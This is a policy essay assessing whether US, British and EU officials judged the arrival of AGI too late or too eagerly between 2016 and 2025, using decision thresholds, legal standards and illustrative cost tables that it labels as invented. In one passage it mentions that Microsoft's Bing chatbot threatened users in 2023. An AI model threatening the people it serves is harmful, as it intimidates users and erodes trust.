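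Their paper appeared in August 2021, so a reviewer can't assume that officials knew of the full proposal in 2020. But officials could have known its main parts, because the 2016 council had recommended monitoring and technical hiring, and OpenAI had shown in 2018 how to estimate training compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) includes more demanding ideas, such as compulsory reporting of training compute and an international register of AI chips, but that isn't evidence that anyone had offered them to ministers in 2020.

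The table below applies the threshold to four measures a government might have considered in 2020. The figures are invented, cover ten years and are in millions of dollars.

| Measure | Cost | Benefit with or without AGI | Further loss averted if AGI arrives by 2036 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring 50 specialists | 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Tracking compute and benchmarks in published work | 20 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
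| Building a testing laboratory | 300 | 100 | 4,000 | 5% |
| Limiting the size of the largest training runs | 20,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 40% |

On these figures, hiring and tracking are justified even for an official who gives AGI by 2036 only a 2 percent chance. The laboratory is justified at 10 percent but not at 2 percent. The limit on training runs is not justified even at 30 percent, which would have been a high but defensible forecast in late 2020. An official who wrongly put the chance at 2 percent would have made only one wrong decision out of four, rejecting the laboratory.

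The losses are the hardest figures to estimate. If they were all ten times smaller, tracking would be justified only at a probability above 10 percent, the laboratory only above 50 percent, and the limit not at any probability. If they were all ten times larger, the limit would be justified at any probability above 4 percent. People who disagree about restricting AI development may therefore agree about when AGI will arrive and differ only about how much damage it could do, or how much of that damage a limit would prevent. The case for hiring specialists hardly depends on the losses, because they would be worth their salaries even without AGI.

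The cheaper measures are also easier to reverse. A government can move specialists to other work if AI progress stalls, but it can't recover years of research that a limit prevented. Recruiting and training specialists takes time, so a ministry that starts after a crisis has begun will get little help from them during it. On these figures, tracking would cost $2 million a year, about 0.17 percent of the $1.2 billion that the American government was expected to spend on unclassified AI research in 2016. It would be hard to justify waiting for better evidence before spending that amount.

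Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it acts. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence first can make the evidence harder to collect, because companies choose what to disclose. Its example is Microsoft, which never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. The paper was partly a response to an article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, who wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". The two positions are compatible for most of the table, because strong evidence is a sensible requirement for a $20 billion restriction but not for a $20 million effort to gather evidence.

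### Skill and the threshold for warning

An office that fails to warn ministers of a serious danger may have poor judgement, or it may have good judgement but be reluctant to issue warnings. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers used signal detection theory to separate these two explanations in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011). They imagined two forecasters who are equally good at telling stable dictatorships from unstable ones. One accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss, and the other accepts many misses to avoid a single false alarm.

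Suppose an office scores the evidence for each possible threat and warns ministers when the score passes a cut-off. Scores for false threats average 0 and scores for real ones average 1, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap a good deal, so no cut-off avoids both false alarms and missed threats. A more skilled office gathers or reads the evidence better, so its scores for real threats average 2.

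| Office | Cut-off | Real threats it warns about | False threats it warns about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to warn | 1.5 | 31% | 7% |
| Eager to warn | −0.5 | 93% | 69% |
| Reluctant, more skilled | 1.6 | 66% | 5% |
| Eager, more skilled | 0 | 98% | 50% |

The eager office catches three times as many real threats as the reluctant one, but it also warns about most of the false threats. It is no better at judging evidence. An office can catch more real threats while raising fewer false alarms only if it gets better at judging evidence.

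Tetlock and Mellers think political blame mostly moves the cut-off for issuing a warning. Critics faulted American intelligence for failing to connect the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then for inferring too much from the evidence before the invasion of Iraq. An agency punished for a miss starts to warn more readily, gains a reputation for false alarms, and then becomes more reluctant to warn. Tetlock and Mellers call this cycle "accountability ping-pong". It also encourages agencies to write forecasts too vague to prove wrong.

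Complaints that AI forecasts were late or excessive could easily drive the same cycle. A science ministry blamed for ignoring GPT-3 might alert ministers to every new model, and critics would then accuse it of believing the industry's hype. Both criticisms could be fair, and the ministry might still be no better at judging AI. To measure its skill, a reviewer needs its record on many questions, including the times when it was right not to raise an alert. Tetlock and Mellers admit that nobody knows how skilled intelligence agencies are or how much they could improve, and that their curves illustrating the potential gain are speculative.

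Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, want analysts to report honest probabilities and elected politicians to decide how to trade misses against false alarms. Some analysts defend exaggeration on the grounds that underestimating an enemy is far worse than overestimating one, which Tetlock and Mellers call the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence. Exaggerating for this reason counts the same loss twice. In the table of measures for 2020, the 5 percent threshold for building the laboratory already accounts for the damage from AGI. If the evidence supports 2 percent and an analyst reports 10 because a miss would be terrible, the minister will build a laboratory that the minister's own valuation of the damage doesn't justify.

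### Standards from law and treaties

Courts have long had to judge people who acted under uncertainty. In American negligence law, the best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. This is the action threshold in another form, but courts apply it only after an accident, so hindsight bias can distort it.

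Company directors get more lenient treatment. Under the business judgment rule, American courts presume that directors made a decision honestly, on an informed basis and in the company's interest, and won't hold them liable merely because it lost money. Directors lose this protection if they didn't inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), directors had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting at which they had seen almost nothing in writing, and Delaware's supreme court held them liable without needing to find that the sale was a bad one.

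The precautionary principle is meant for dangers that science hasn't yet established. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) discusses how this might apply to AI. Opponents of precaution object that AI's benefits are concrete and its extreme risks speculative, so regulation should wait until regulators know more. The declaration covers only cost-effective measures, not every possible precaution, which partly addresses this objection. A stricter version requires anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe.

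These standards can lead to different judgments of an official who refused to fund the testing laboratory in 2020. Under Hand's test, the refusal was wrong if the evidence then supported a probability above 5 percent. Under the business judgment rule, the official did nothing wrong if they had consulted people with different views and read the advice, even if most of their colleagues would have built the laboratory. Under the Rio wording, the official could have refused because the laboratory was poor value, but not simply because experts disagreed about AGI.

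Hand's test is better for judging the policy, and the business judgment rule is fairer for deciding whether to blame a person, because a government can make a mistake without any individual having behaved badly.

### How often precautions prove unnecessary

Opponents of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner checked this by collecting 88 cases that critics had called false alarms about health or the environment. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the suspected risk didn't exist.

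| Finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence was still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No regulator had acted | 11 |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

Besides swine flu, the genuine false alarms were a 1977 rule requiring a cancer warning on saccharin, American regulators' long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are few compared with misses, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid precautions.

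The study is good evidence that critics use the term "false alarm" too freely, but we can't use it to estimate how often precautions prove unnecessary. The researchers found four false alarms among 88 complaints by critics, and nobody knows how many precautions there were in total. If we count only the cases the researchers classed as either a real risk or a false alarm, the share is four out of 32, or one in eight. Their definition of a false alarm also leaves out alarms that did harm without any regulation. False claims that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism led many British parents to refuse it, but the case doesn't count because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

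In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that an earlier report of the same research had labelled many highly uncertain risks as "real". Even a real risk may be too small to justify the rule against it. Hansen and Tickner counted acid rain as real because it had damaged some sensitive mountain forests in the eastern United States, but that damage doesn't show that controls on acid rain passed their action threshold. The misses Hansen and Tickner had in mind came largely from an earlier volume by the same agency, whose case studies were all misses. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones, but that request is no substitute for counting both kinds of error in the same set of decisions.

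Comparing the consequences of the four false alarms is more useful for AI policy. Saccharin stayed on sale with a label, and food companies had other ways to kill bacteria. Only the swine flu programme, which vaccinated 40 million people within a few months, killed anybody. Hansen and Tickner recommend taking particular care with large-scale actions and designing decisions so that officials can reverse them when the evidence changes.

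### When people disagree about values

All these calculations need a figure for the loss, and evidence cannot determine how much weight to give to lives, freedom, economic growth or people not yet born. Two ministers with the same forecast can therefore reach opposite decisions without either making a mistake.

Some philosophers think values affect the forecast too. According to the argument from inductive risk, anyone who decides that the evidence is strong enough to assert something has to consider how bad it would be to be wrong. MacGillivray (2019) rejects this argument and defends value-neutral risk assessment. Hicks, Magnus and Wright respond in *reply to MacGillivray* that almost all scientific inference carries an unavoidable possibility of error. The argument seems right about a flat statement such as the 2016 forecast, because the committee had to decide what chance of error it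 could accept before writing it. It applies much less to "10 percent by 2036", which leaves readers to decide whether 10 percent is enough to worry about.

A reviewer can divide a measure's cost by the probability of harm to find the smallest loss that would justify the measure. If that probability is 10 percent, an official who rejects a $10 million measure must believe it would avert less than $100 million of damage, and the reviewer can ask whether the official would have defended that figure in public. The reviewer can also check for consistency. If a government spends $50 million to avert $5 billion of flood damage, it is willing to act on a 1 percent chance. It can't then dismiss an equally cost-effective AI measure on the grounds that a 5 percent chance is too small.

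The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, say that estimating the chance of AGI risk "is not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate it. But ministers still have to decide, and they need to know only whether the chance is above or below the threshold. An official in 2016 who accepted the cost and loss figures behind a measure's 1 percent threshold, but still refused the measure, was acting as if AGI had less than a 1 percent chance. That would have been hard to defend when the council's footnote cited experts who expected AGI as early as 2030.

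## The complaint of lateness tested on US and British statements

People who say that governments saw AGI coming too late are usually talking about seven years of statements by several bodies. Officials who doubted AGI in spring 2023 could draw on evidence that did not exist in October 2016, such as GPT-3 and their own conversations with ChatGPT. The complaint therefore needs a separate verdict for each date. The main dates to test are October 2016, when the White House published its report; March 2021, when an American commission on AI and national security published its own; and spring 2023, when ministers had to respond to ChatGPT and GPT-4.

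### October 2016: the White House report

Much of the case against the White House comes from its own report. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that the pace of improvement since about 2010 had surprised AI experts. In an image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. If experts had recently underestimated AI, officials had a reason to give early dates for AGI more weight than the experts did. The council instead adopted the experts' view without adjusting it.

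The council did so because it saw a "broad chasm" between narrow AI and AGI, and thought that decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems had made little progress. In a footnote, it explained that each application seemed to need its own methods, so researchers could not turn a solution to one problem into general intelligence. That was a fair description of AI in 2016. Later officials could watch for a single method that began to work across many applications, since the forecast would then lose its main support.

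The council's best defence is the advice it received. The White House had asked the public for comments on AI that summer, and MIRI published a selection of the replies. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society, told officials that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligent AI. Sven Koenig, writing for the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, thought broadly intelligent superhuman systems were decades away and might never arrive. Even Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that aligning AI with its users' values would be important "over the very long term".

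None of these people had polled their colleagues. But if "very unlikely" meant 10 percent, Holdren and Smith were also within the range of answers in the 2016 survey of researchers, though at the bottom.

MIRI and Bill Hibbard reacted differently to the report that autumn because they were judging different things. MIRI, whose staff worried about AGI more than almost anyone, called the result "very promising" because it liked the attention to AI risk. It had sent officials its own submission and may have been relieved that they hadn't dismissed it. Hibbard said that the White House had underestimated how large the effects of AI would be. He expected AI eventually to do every job better and more cheaply than people, and he worried about how talking machines might manipulate children who had learned to speak from them.

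But Hibbard gave no dates, and nothing in his essay contradicts "at least decades", so critics can't say he predicted in 2016 that AGI would come sooner. His more useful point was that officials had made weak recommendations about transparency because they underestimated AI. He wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced system, and the government to detect and analyse powerful systems as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. There would have been little for such a large programme to detect in 2016, though paying a few people to keep a list of the largest systems would have cost almost nothing.

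President Obama explained the case for waiting in an interview with *Wired*. He thought it somewhat prudent to think about benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it took three or five decades, he said, later generations could see it coming and work out what to do. This plan is reasonable as long as somebody keeps watching the benchmarks. The council had recommended that officials watch them, but Holdren left in January 2017 and the White House then had no Senate-confirmed science director for almost two years.

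Officials could also have funded inexpensive research. Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sent the White House four research topics that he called "shovel ready". They included how to supervise a learning system when feedback on its behaviour is sparse and how to keep it from resisting interruption. Goodfellow suggested that public money could help researchers start before serious problems arose. In 2023 the National Science Foundation and two philanthropic partners offered $20 million for research on the safety of learning systems. The government could easily have afforded a programme of that size in 2016.

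The White House was therefore overconfident in October 2016, but it wasn't late. Its clearest mistake was to describe a divided field as having a consensus. The forecast was defensible, and the recommendations were mostly sensible for a government that gave AGI a 10 percent chance. The White House would count as late, however, if records of the subcommittee that wrote the report showed that an intelligence agency represented on it had submitted a well-argued estimate of at least a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and that the subcommittee had left it out.

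### 2017 and 2018: the same view, repeated

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the US government on defence, answered questions about AGI from the Pentagon's research office in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for machines to acquire knowledge in a general way, the scientists replied, "Generally speaking, no." They saw a revolution in AI but "no present signs" of one in AGI, and advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest.

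JASON gave no date, so this was a description of the present and not a forecast, and it was a reasonable one. Seventeen people had briefed the group: nine academics, seven officials and Peter Norvig of Google. The academics included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who takes the dangers of AGI seriously and spoke on the prospects for general intelligence. JASON had therefore already heard from someone who disagreed when it wrote that most computer scientists found claims of an existential threat "at best uninformed".

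They were willing to believe good news about AI in general. Their summary described self-driving cars as "limited less by technology than by policy", which was far too optimistic. A reviewer who assumes that doubters of AGI were simply conservative would have trouble explaining that sentence.

JASON also gave the Pentagon reasons to revisit its advice later. It recommended only modest spending on AGI because AGI was "not currently a rapidly advancing area", so the advice would no longer apply if that changed. It wanted the Pentagon to keep knowledgeable staff who would track the fastest-moving parts of the field. It also observed that leading research was increasingly limited to organisations with large datasets and many graphics chips.

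The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence took a similar view in *AI in the UK* (2018). It found "little to no progress" towards AGI, and thought that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". The committee received 223 written submissions, questioned 57 witnesses, visited DeepMind and took a lesson in programming a neural network, but the only source it gave for the statement about AGI was a submission from one computer scientist, Michael Wooldridge.

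They could have mentioned at least one sign of progress. In December 2017, three months after their visit, DeepMind published AlphaZero, a single program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. One milestone that researchers had given the White House was a single method for work that once needed several. AlphaZero met a modest version of it, limited to three board games, so it was defensible to claim "little" progress but not "no" progress.

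Within days of the peers' report, the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network complained in *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) that they had brushed aside superintelligence. But the peers published exactly a month before OpenAI's post on the growth of computing power and two years before GPT-3. Like JASON, they wrote before the strongest evidence for a change of mind had appeared.

### March 2021: the National Security Commission on AI

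By March 2021 that evidence had appeared. Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws, and OpenAI had released GPT-3. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018, was unusually well placed to interpret both. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had been the head of Google, and another commissioner, Eric Horvitz, was the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, which had taken an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020.

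The commissioners knew about GPT-3. In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, they cited the GPT-3 paper and wrote that few people five years earlier would have predicted software whose text was almost indistinguishable from human prose. They saw "no AI slowdown in sight".

The NSCAI commissioners' forecast of AGI is in a draft from January 2021, and the verdict here is based on that draft's wording. NSCAI (2021) described AGI as the goal of extending AI beyond "narrow, vertical wedges of expertise", and wrote that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". The commissioners gave no survey or calculation to support this forecast. The passage's only note lists two popular web articles about companies working on AGI.

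They also seem to have missed what was most surprising about GPT-3, treating it as a program that writes well. In a footnote on the limits of machine learning, they wrote that current systems "are trained to solve narrow tasks and lack generalization". But Brown and colleagues had just described one model that could attempt translation, arithmetic and analogies without separate training for each. The White House had based its 2016 forecast on the need for different methods for different applications, and this public result weakened that argument.

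The commissioners expected the next decade of research to focus on adding existing knowledge to AI systems, finding new ways of learning, and making systems more reliable. Their account of where research was heading includes neither the scaling laws nor OpenAI's compute trend. They noticed that leading research needed more and more computing power, but they discussed this as a disadvantage for universities and small companies, as JASON had four years earlier, and didn't ask what it implied about how fast AI would improve.

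If "decades" means at least two, the White House ruled out AGI before October 2036, and the commission later ruled out the breakthroughs before early 2041. Because each group counted two decades from when it was writing, the earliest date officials allowed for moved more than four years further into the future, even though most of the new evidence in between pointed to faster progress.

Working out how far the forecast should have moved takes two steps. Suppose Holdren and Smith meant 10 percent, spread evenly over 20 years. By March 2021 about four and a half years had passed without AGI. On its own, that would lower the chance of AGI by October 2036 to

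$$\frac{0.10 \times 15.5/20}{1 - 0.10 \times 4.5/20} = \frac{0.0775}{0.9775} \approx 0.079.$$

GPT-3's results would then raise the estimated probability of AGI by 2036. A sceptic who thought the results were 1.5 times likelier if AGI was coming by 2036 than if it was not would raise the estimate to 11 percent. An enthusiast who thought them five times likelier would raise it to 30 percent. A careful sceptic could therefore have ended up close to the White House's initial position.

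A large part of the commission's defence is that the surveys then available still put the median date for human-level AI decades away. The commissioners also wrote that the best systems lacked common sense, and GPT-3's test results supported them. Despite their doubts about when more general AI would come, they wanted the United States to study and work towards it. It would be hard to call them complacent, because they also asked the government to double its spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

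If probability rises steadily between the dates in Cotra's September 2020 forecast, transformative AI has about a 28 percent chance of arriving by 2041. An informed reader of the same evidence could therefore have given those odds to something the commission called "decades away" without qualification. In 2016 the White House had at least written "very unlikely" and cited experts who disagreed.

The draft is also vague about what the commissioners were predicting. If AGI means AI that goes beyond narrow wedges of expertise, the forecast has already failed, because a single model can now write software, prove theorems and draft contracts. If they meant human ability in all areas, the question is still open. The commissioners shouldn't be faulted for the outcome, but they could have cleared up the ambiguity in 2021.

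The commissioners had no trouble reaching decision-makers. They presented their final report to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives on 12 March 2021, less than two weeks after publishing it (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021, *Joint Written Testimony*). Schmidt and Work wrote in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* that Americans had "not yet grappled" with how profoundly AI would affect their economy, security and welfare. The urgency came mostly from competition with China, which the commissioners thought could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

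The commission was therefore late about AGI in March 2021, because it failed to revise an old forecast. The fault was moderate, since the smallest defensible revision was small. The commissioners stated as fact something they should have given a probability. A working paper from 2020 could overturn this verdict if it showed that they had weighed the scaling laws and given AGI by 2041 a chance of, say, 20 percent, because their only mistake would then be poor wording.

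### Britain's strategy of September 2021

Six months later the British government published its National AI Strategy, which shows a larger change of mind. The government wrote that it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with what people want, and it recognised access to computing power as a dominant factor in the AI breakthroughs of the previous decade. It gave no date or probability for AGI, but its position differed greatly from the peers' remarks of 2018 about fears out of kilter with reality.

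Parliament had been hearing such concerns directly. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which sat in 2020 and 2021, questioned researchers about dangers from technology. The researchers came from two Cambridge centres, one on existential risk and the other on the future of intelligence.

However, a government can call a risk serious without spending anything on it. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a minister told Parliament in December 2025 that the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously". The wording is nearly the same as in 2021, although AI had changed enormously in between. The government's spending is better evidence of what it believed.

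Officials promised in the strategy to assess long-term AI risks and to look at how much technical expertise the government had, which turned out to be very little. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote in the first progress report of the government's new AI taskforce that when he took charge of it in June 2023, the department responsible had one full-time researcher with experience of the most advanced systems. A government that took AGI seriously in September 2021 could have hired ten such people for a few million pounds a year.

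By autumn 2021, British officials were thus late in taking an inexpensive precaution, which was to have a team of specialists follow large language models and brief ministers, though they were not late in their beliefs. The first judgment would be wrong if GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, already had such a team.

### Spring 2023: ChatGPT and GPT-4

British politicians reacted to ChatGPT within weeks. The first hearing recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) took place on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. The first two witnesses were Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen, both from Oxford, and Cohen told members of Parliament that superhuman AI could kill everyone. In mid-March, the same week OpenAI released GPT-4, the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large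 general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

Critics can point to the white paper on AI regulation that the government published on 29 March, two weeks after GPT-4. Ministers proposed to leave AI to existing regulators and pass no new law at first. They mentioned existential risk from AGI only as an example of a high-impact, low-probability risk, without saying how low the probability was. They then changed course quickly, giving the taskforce £100 million in April and announcing a global summit on AI safety in June. By Ikani and colleagues' test, such a sudden shift of staff and attention suggests that officials were surprised.

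Surprise doesn't prove lateness, though. Officials had been working on the white paper since 2022 and could hardly have rewritten it in the fortnight after GPT-4. It is fairer to compare them with the researchers surveyed in 2022, who still expected human-level AI to be decades away. By the next survey, in autumn 2023, researchers expected it much sooner. Ministers who changed their minds in spring 2023 did so at about the same time as the experts, perhaps a little earlier.

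American officials spoke more cautiously. In late January the National Institute of Standards and Technology published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it had begun before ChatGPT existed. In April a reporter asked President Biden whether AI was dangerous, and he said it remained to be seen but could be. In May Vice President Harris met the heads of four leading AI companies. None of this included a forecast of AGI, so a reviewer has nothing to score. The administration now had good reason to ask its agencies for probabilities, but it didn't publish any.

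The British government then had to build its expertise from almost nothing. On 12 September Hogarth gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee for *Large language models* (2023) as chair of what was now the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the Bletchley Park summit in early November, the government launched the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. On 8 November Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, answered questions from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee for *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The government had moved from a white paper that relied on existing regulators to a state laboratory for testing advanced models in seven months.

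Neither government was late to update in spring 2023. A lack of specialists held them back, and they could have hired those specialists two or more years earlier. This verdict would most likely change if OpenAI or Microsoft had demonstrated GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training by August 2022, to ministers or senior officials that autumn. Those people would then have had strong evidence months before the public did, and a response that began in March would have been slow.

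### What could have come sooner

The dates of four measures show where the delays were longest. The second column gives an early published basis for each.

| Measure | Early basis | Adopted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A global summit on AI | April 2018, the Lords committee | November 2023 | 5 years 7 months |
| Compulsory reporting of the largest American training runs | May 2018, OpenAI's figures on compute | October 2023 | 5 years 5 months |
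| A British body that tests advanced models | August 2021, Whittlestone and Clark | November 2023 | 2 years 3 months |
| American export controls on AI chips | January 2021, the NSCAI draft | October 2022 | 1 year 9 months |

Some of these gaps look worse than they are. The peers wanted a summit to agree on norms for developing and using AI in general, not the most advanced models in particular. OpenAI's post gave officials a reason to track training runs but didn't propose a reporting rule.

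Even so, the most confrontational measure came fastest. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, which cost American companies business and angered the Chinese government. Officials could justify this without any view on AGI, because the same chips help with weapons research and surveillance. They had also already been moving in that direction. From 2018 the United States had pressed the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and the table of contents of NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* lists a part on protecting American technology advantages. The commission's draft then recommended "targeted tools like export controls".

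It would be harder to argue that the controls should have come in 2017. JASON discussed AI chips at length that January, including a family that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had helped to design. It advised the Pentagon to consider investing in its own specialised chips but didn't suggest restricting anyone else's.

The delay in tracking training runs is much harder to excuse. Officials could have started without a law, because developers published most of the figures until 2023. In January 2022 Lohn and Musser reported that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much computing power as the best-known model of 2012. A government office could have kept a record of such figures from 2018. At the invented but plausible costs used earlier, a tracking programme would have been worthwhile for anyone who gave AGI by 2036 more than a 1 percent chance, and even the lowest reading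 of "very unlikely" is above 1 percent.

The complaint of lateness holds against the American government regardless of what the forecast should have been. The government's own council had recommended monitoring progress, a method for doing so was public, and the government had a forecast high enough to justify the expense. The complaint would fail if records showed that an agency had privately tracked progress this way between 2018 and 2022 and sent the results to the White House.

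After Britain acted, some critics thought it had gone too far. In February 2024, three months after the AI Safety Institute was set up, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) published its report on large language models. The committee found that the government's approach had become "too focused on a narrow view of AI safety", according to the Society for Computers and Law. It wanted ministers to pay more attention to AI's opportunities and near-term risks, and warned that a few large technology companies might dominate the market and capture their regulators.

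## The complaint of excess tested on the European Commission's statement of May 2025

Officials can also expect too much of AI too soon. A statement by Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, is a good test case. She said in a speech about the next EU budget on 20 May 2025 that during talks on the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", and added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

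A reviewer should judge separately whether her claim fitted the evidence, whether her sources were good, whether she had changed her mind by the right amount, and whether the claim supported the policy she proposed. A politician can, for example, misjudge AI and still draw a sensible conclusion about a budget.

### The scientists' letter and the Commission's reply

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to the Italian news site L'Indipendente (*La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*).

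On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories, and *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reported more than 200 a week later. The signatories worked in fields from computer science to psychology and sociology. They called the statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and understood from the Commission's answer that von der Leyen had relied on Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. They dismissed the three executives' claims as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", in a passage that peberanek reproduces in *AI a velká očekávání (4)*.

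A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that AI was advancing more quickly than "older forecasts" had implied, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's report *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The spokesperson added that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios, not guessing the future.

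The signatories named only the three executives as the Commission's sources. L'Indipendente adds Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and reports that the Commission also cited scientific literature and its own staff's professional knowledge. The longer list is probably right, because adding a respectable name would not obviously help an article hostile to the Commission. The signatories were correct about the executives but apparently left out Bengio, the source who least suited their argument.

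At least one link in the Commission's answer came from ChatGPT, as the ICCL pointed out in a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU bodies. RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT* reports the Commission's response that its staff use AI under guidelines and with human oversight. Someone may have used ChatGPT to look for support only after the ICCL's request arrived. In that case, the list of sources shows what staff could find in the summer of 2025, and the speechwriter may have read none of it in May. The link alone doesn't show when the search took place.

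### What she predicted

The statement has a date, the end of 2026, and "we expect" implies a probability above 50 percent. The event is harder to test, because "approach" sets no threshold and "human reasoning" could mean anything from solving exam questions to running a company.

Others soon restated the claim in stronger terms. MLex summarised it as a prediction that AI would "reach" human-level reasoning. Combs, in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, described it as a statement about superintelligence, a word that appears nowhere in the speech. The table gives three readings of what von der Leyen said.

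| Reading of "approach human reasoning" | How it looked in May 2025 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on written tests of reasoning in several subjects | Had already happened | True |
| AI does long, difficult intellectual work about as well as skilled people in many fields, with some gaps | Possible, but not the likeliest outcome | Arguably true |
| AI matches a person at every cognitive task | Very unlikely | Has not happened |

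The middle reading is the fairest. The first is too weak, because nobody would announce that AI would do next year what it had already done. The last is too strong, because she said "approach". The Commission was therefore right to reply that she had not predicted human-level AI. But the spokesperson also recast her statement as a planning assumption, although "we expect this to happen" is a forecast.

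Von der Leyen had been more careful three months earlier. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris on 11 February 2025, she said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time" (von der Leyen, 2025). She was accurately reporting other people's opinion. The May statement changed "some expect" to "we expect". It allowed up to ten months longer, but it committed the Commission to a view that it had previously only reported.

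### Where 2050 came from

The first half of the statement is also a claim about the past. The Commission proposed the current budget in May 2018, under von der Leyen's predecessor Jean-Claude Juncker, and the EU adopted it in December 2020. If officials thought during those talks that AI would approach human reasoning around 2050, some briefing or forecast from the time might include that date.

Von der Leyen cited no such document, and the press accounts of the Commission's disclosure don't mention one. The spokesperson's reference to "older forecasts" suggests that 2050 may have been a typical expert estimate of the period that someone attributed to "we" in 2025. A note from 2018 to 2020 containing the figure would settle the question.

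The date is at least plausible. Researchers surveyed in 2016 and 2019 gave median forecasts of about 2060, and Ajeya Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050, so an official who asked an expert during the budget talks could easily have heard "around 2050".

But those forecasters were estimating when AI would match people or transform the economy. If von der Leyen took 2050 from forecasts like theirs and then applied "next year" to AI approaching human reasoning, which is an easier milestone, part of the 24-year shift comes from changing the event being forecast.

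The memory itself may also be unreliable. Ikani and colleagues warned that decision-makers may exaggerate how surprised they were. A president who wants a more flexible budget has a stronger case if the last budget rested on a forecast that failed badly.

### The evidence of May 2025

According to CADE's summary of the letter, *Scientists urge European Commission to retract "unscientific" AI claims*, the signatories held that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. Their claim was too strong, because quite a lot of such data existed by May 2025.

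The best of it came from reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024 and reported that it had beaten people with doctorates on difficult science questions. Its successor, o3, scored between 76 and 88 percent that December on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve but on which earlier models had done very poorly.

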